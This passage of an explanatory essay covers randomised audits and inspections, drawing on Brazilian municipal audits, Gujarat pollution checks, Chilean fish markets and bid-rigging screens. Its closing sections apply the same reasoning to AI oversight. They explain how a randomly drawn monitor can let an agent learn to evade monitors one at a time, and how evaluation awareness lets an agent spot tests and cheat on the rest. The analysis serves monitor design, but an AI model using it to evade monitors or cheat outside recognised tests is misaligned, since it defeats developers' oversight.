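share to check = gain from cheating ÷ (catch rate × penalty)

If firms knew which half the authority would check, they could cheat on the other half. The lottery makes the same number of checks deter cheating on every contract. (In Lacasse's model, too, the authority has to keep bidders guessing about whether it will investigate.)

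Now suppose firms learn to disguise their cheating, and a check catches only a tenth of it. Even if the authority checks every contract, a firm that cheats expects to pay only 4, which is less than the gain of 10. The authority would have to raise the penalty to 100 or find a better test.

An authority may also have too few checks to deter everyone. In Lazear's speeding example, police in that position do better to concentrate on part of the road and announce which part.

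*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out when this kind of concentration is best. In its example, half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain to be caught. Half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, with the same share of potential offenders in each group. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, all 50 potential offenders commit crimes. If they check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes, only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes do.

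Police should spread checks evenly if the first few deter the most crime, and concentrate them if a few checks do little but many do a lot. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that police who want to minimise crime never need to divide otherwise identical people into more than two groups.

A crackdown works only if people know which group they are in and can't easily switch. Road builders who depend on a local asphalt plant would struggle to move their bid rigging to another region, but a software supplier that bids nationwide might do so easily.

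### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Since 2003, Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General has drawn lots to choose which municipalities to audit. It holds the draw in public, alongside the national lottery, and then randomly selects which federally funded projects to inspect. A team of 10 to 15 auditors spends a week or two examining the accounts and visiting the sites.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action 20 percent more likely. To estimate the fall in corruption, they compared municipalities that had been audited before with municipalities being audited for the first time. Both groups faced the same audit lottery, so the 8 percent measures the effect of having been through an audit. The lottery may reduce corruption further by restraining mayors whose municipalities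 it has never picked.

A 2016 draft of the paper gives some evidence that it does. In municipalities with an AM radio station, each additional neighbour audited reduced corruption by 7.5 percent. Neighbours' audits had no detectable effect where there were no local media to report them.

The draft also describes a more direct test of the threat of an audit, by Zamboni and Litschig (2015). In May 2009 the Comptroller General told 120 municipalities that it would pick 30 of them for audit a year later. This raised their risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

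Avis and colleagues checked whether mayors had learned to hide corruption better. Past audits did not change the mix of embezzlement, procurement fraud and inflated invoices, or how municipalities divided their budgets. Auditors also found no less corruption when they returned to the same sectors. These tests can't rule out perfect concealment, since they rely on corruption that auditors detected. But a mayor can't know which projects the lottery will pick, and an unfinished school is hard to hide from a visiting auditor.

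Much corruption continued despite the lottery. In a sample of audit reports, auditors found that officials had diverted 30 percent of the money examined. The average municipality had a 1.3 percent chance of an audit in each lottery. Over a mayor's term, the chance ranged by state from 8.6 percent in Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro.

### What random inspections gave up in Gujarat

An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had a more disappointing result. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary by the research network J-PAL, researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned 481 of 960 heavily polluting plants to receive extra inspections. Each was to get at least one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator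 could not choose which of the 481 plants got the extra visits.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants complied only slightly better, even though the number of inspections roughly doubled. The random visits also found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. When the regulator used its own judgment, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might make ten visits to those it expected to be dirtiest.

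In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator had poor information about pollution. This estimate depends on their model of how plants respond.

An authority that investigates tenders at random forgoes the same kind of information. In the earlier invented example of 10,000 tenders, it should find about 30 rigged tenders if it investigates 100 flagged ones, and 5 if it picks 100 at random from the whole pool.

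But a random sample of the tenders that passed can show whether cartels have learned to pass the screen or have mostly stopped rigging bids, because those tenders look very different in the two cases. The number of flags can't show which has happened.

| | At first | Cartels learn to pass | Three-quarters of the rigging stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenders flagged | 1,350 | 1,050 | 1,087 |
| Rigged share of flagged tenders | 30% | 10% | 9% |
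| Rigged share of passed tenders | 1.2% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

A random sample of 1,000 tenders that passed the screen would contain about 45 rigged ones if cartels had adapted and about 3 if most had stopped rigging. An authority could therefore spend most of its effort on flagged tenders and a small part on a random sample of the rest, much as the IRS uses random audits to check its scoring formula.

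A competition authority would have difficulty examining a random sample, because random selection can't help justify a raid the way a flag can. The authority might have to settle for milder checks, such as asking losing bidders for the estimates behind their bids. This could expose a ring that made up its losing bids, but the Ticino cartel required its members to have such estimates ready.

### Choosing when to check

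Random timing worked well against illegal fish sellers in Chile. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. *Slippery Fish* describes a trial in which inspectors visited some groups of vendors on a regular schedule and others on days the researchers varied at random. A vendor caught breaking the ban could lose about two weeks' earnings.

Unpredictable visits reduced the share of stalls selling hake by 19 percentage points compared with markets that had no inspections. Predictable visits reduced it by 6 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two was significant at the 5 percent level. Vendors moved between markets during the week and tended to sell hake where inspectors had not been.

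Varying the day of inspections did not stop vendors from learning how inspectors searched. After the fourth visit, virtually every vendor who still sold hake either hid it or kept it on ice and claimed to have frozen it before the ban. Both tactics could work on any day, so vendors who used them did not need to predict when inspectors would come.

Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan tried a similar approach to drunk driving. Some police stations always held their checkpoints at the spot they thought best for catching drunk drivers, while others rotated them at random among their three best spots. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, report that night-time accidents fell by about 17 percent and night-time deaths by about 25 percent. The abstract gives these figures for the rotating checkpoints and the introduction for all stations with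 checkpoints, but in both, the reductions are attributed mainly to the rotation. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect.

Even so, Banerjee and colleagues do not conclude that police should always rotate. Drivers in Rajasthan had almost no experience of checkpoints, and the researchers' model suggests that the best campaign would last about 100 days, to convince drivers that police were checking every road. If drivers had known the police's plan from the start, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90 percent of the checkpoints on the drivers' favourite road.

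The best timing for inspections also depends on the job. *Timing of Inspections Predictable*, a theoretical paper, finds that random inspections are best when a worker's effort mainly delays breakdowns, as a maintenance engineer's does. It finds that periodic inspections are best when effort mainly speeds up breakthroughs, as a researcher's might.

Ortner and colleagues mostly assume that the authority tests for cartels on a fixed date. They note that their main results still hold if the date is random and follows an exponential distribution, so the test is equally likely to come soon however long the firms have waited. A safe test therefore doesn't need a fixed date to avoid strengthening cartels.

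But a random date doesn't make an unsafe test safe. Take the earlier example of two firms that couldn't collude if there were no authority, because each values profit on the next contract at only 40 percent of profit on this one. Suppose the authority will run its test for sudden price changes only once, and tosses a coin after each contract to decide whether to run it then. The fine is 320. The firms agree to bid 100 until the test and to bid zero if anyone cheats.

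A firm that keeps to the agreement earns 50 on average from this contract, and the collusion has a one-in-two chance of continuing to the next. Keeping to the agreement is therefore worth 50 ÷ (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 62.5. A firm that undercuts its rival earns almost 100 now, but the price then falls to zero and the firm can expect a fine worth about 40 today, so undercutting is worth only about 60. The threat of the fine holds the cartel together even though nobody knows when the test will come.

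### Choosing which test to use

Choosing the screen at random can make evasion more expensive. Suppose, as before, that cheating gains 10 and the penalty is 40, and that the authority checks every contract. A screen catches half of the rings that have not adapted to it and none of those that have. Adapting to a screen costs 4.

If the authority always uses the same screen, a ring pays 4 to beat it and keeps 6. If the authority instead draws one of three screens for each contract, the ring has to decide how many to prepare for. Its expected profit is:

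10 − cost of adapting − 20 × chance of drawing a screen it has not adapted to

| Screens the ring adapts to | Profit if each costs 4 | Profit if each costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −10 |
| One | −7.3 | −5.3 |
| Two | −4.7 | −0.7 |
| All three | −2 | 4 |

If beating each screen costs 4, the ring would have to spend 12 to be safe from all three, so it stops cheating. If each costs 2, the ring can beat all three for 6, and cheating is profitable again. The authority would then need more than five such screens to stop it. If adapting costs nothing, no number of screens is enough, because random screening only multiplies the cost of beating a single screen.

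How much random screening helps depends on how many separate ways the ring needs to disguise its bids. A ring can pass the coefficient of variation, the relative distance and the tests for independence and exchangeability just by rescaling honest bids, so choosing among these four screens at random doesn't make collusion harder to hide. It would be harder to hide if the draw also included a comparison of bids with known costs.

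An authority could also run all three screens on every contract. The ring would still have to spend 12 to be safe, and the authority would catch more of the rings that had not prepared. Computing another statistic from the same bids takes almost no work, so the better reason to draw only one screen is to avoid flagging honest firms. If each screen wrongly flags 5 percent of honest firms, running all three could flag as many as 15 percent, while drawing one keeps the figure at 5 percent. Lotteries save much more when each check is expensive, such as sending a team of auditors to a town.

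### Training an agent against monitors drawn at random

A developer might hope to stop an AI agent from learning to evade a monitor by drawing a different monitor for each training attempt. Suppose there are three monitors. Let w be the chance of drawing a particular monitor and f the chance that it flags the attempt. Then:

expected reward = reward for the task − penalty × (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃)

The part in brackets is the weighted average of the three monitors' flag rates. A developer who used that average as the penalty on every attempt would give the agent the same expected reward. Training adds up small adjustments over many attempts, so the lottery mostly adds noise, and the agent can learn to pass the whole set. (The match is only approximate for training methods that also divide rewards by how widely they vary.)

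Random screening can even make evasion easier to learn. In the table below, a successful attempt earns a reward of 1 unless a monitor flags it. The cheating attempts also pass the task's tests, and each monitor flags a given kind of cheating either always or never.

| Attempt | Average reward, one monitor drawn | Reward, all three monitors run |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 1 |
| Cheating that every monitor flags | 0 | 0 |
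| Cheating that one monitor misses | 0.33 | 0 |
| Cheating that two monitors miss | 0.67 | 0 |
| Cheating that every monitor misses | 1 | 1 |

When one of the three monitors is drawn at random, the agent earns more for each one it learns to evade, so it can gradually learn to evade them all. Running all three would flag more honest attempts, but training would no longer reward partial progress, because cheating would earn nothing until the agent could evade every monitor.

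Having several monitors can still help in either case. If cheating that all three miss is much rarer than honest success, training will reinforce honesty more often than cheating. This benefit comes from the differences between the monitors, so the developer doesn't need to pick monitors at random to get it.

The agent also differs from the ring that stopped cheating because three disguises cost 12. Once the agent has learned to evade a monitor, it can do so on every later task without having to learn again. Evasion remains a disadvantage only if it makes the agent worse at the task.

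An agent trained on average reward also has no particular dislike of risk. The uncertain pay formula that Ederer and colleagues studied worked by making a cautious worker hedge. If a gamble and a safe choice earn the agent the same average reward, uncertainty about the monitor gives it no reason to hedge.

An agent still trains against a monitor that is used only rarely. If a developer randomly selects a monitor for 1 percent of 100,000 training attempts, the agent trains on 1,000 of its verdicts. To withhold a monitor from training, the developer has to never select it there.

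### Random checks on agents at work

Random checks are more useful after training, as long as the developer doesn't use the results for further training. A developer can review a random sample of an agent's tasks to estimate how often the agent misbehaves. Because the developer chooses the sample after the agent has finished the tasks, the agent can't behave better only on the ones the developer will review.

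Suppose an agent completes a million tasks and misbehaves in 100 of them. The developer reviews 1 percent of the tasks, and a review catches half of the misbehaviour it looks at. The chance of catching the agent at least once is about 39 percent. If the reviews find nothing, the developer can calculate roughly how much misbehaviour there might still be, with 95 percent confidence:

highest plausible rate = 3 ÷ (number of reviews × catch rate)

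With 10,000 reviews, the limit is 6 in 10,000, or 600 cases in the million tasks. If the agent has learned to hide its misbehaviour so well that a review catches only a tenth of it, the limit rises to 3,000 cases. A developer who still assumed a catch rate of one half would put the limit at 600 and be far too confident.

Random reviews are also a poor defence against a single disastrous action. In this example, the developer has only a 0.5 percent chance of catching any one action, and the review comes too late to stop it. A cheap monitor that checks every action can prevent some of the damage immediately, and random reviews of the actions it allows can show which harmful ones it misses.

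Developers can also mix artificial tests with known answers into an agent's work at random, as long as the agent can't tell them from real work. Suppose an agent that weighs penalties faces the same stakes as the firm at the start. It gains 10 by cheating and risks a penalty of 40, with a catch rate of one half. If half of its tasks are tests, that is just enough to deter it.

Now suppose evaluation awareness lets the agent recognise four out of five tests. Of 1,000 tasks, 500 are tests, and it recognises 400 of them. The other 100 tests look real to it, as do the 500 real tasks. Cheating on any of these 600 tasks carries an expected penalty of about 3.3, so the agent cheats. To deter it again, the developer would need five tests for every real task.

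Making the tests more realistic would be much cheaper than running so many. A developer could rebuild them from real tasks that the agent has completed and whose correct results are known. But a test also has to keep the agent from doing real damage, which often means faking the responses of other systems, and recent models have become good at detecting fake responses. Reviewing real work avoids this problem, though the reviewer often has to judge the work without knowing the right answer.
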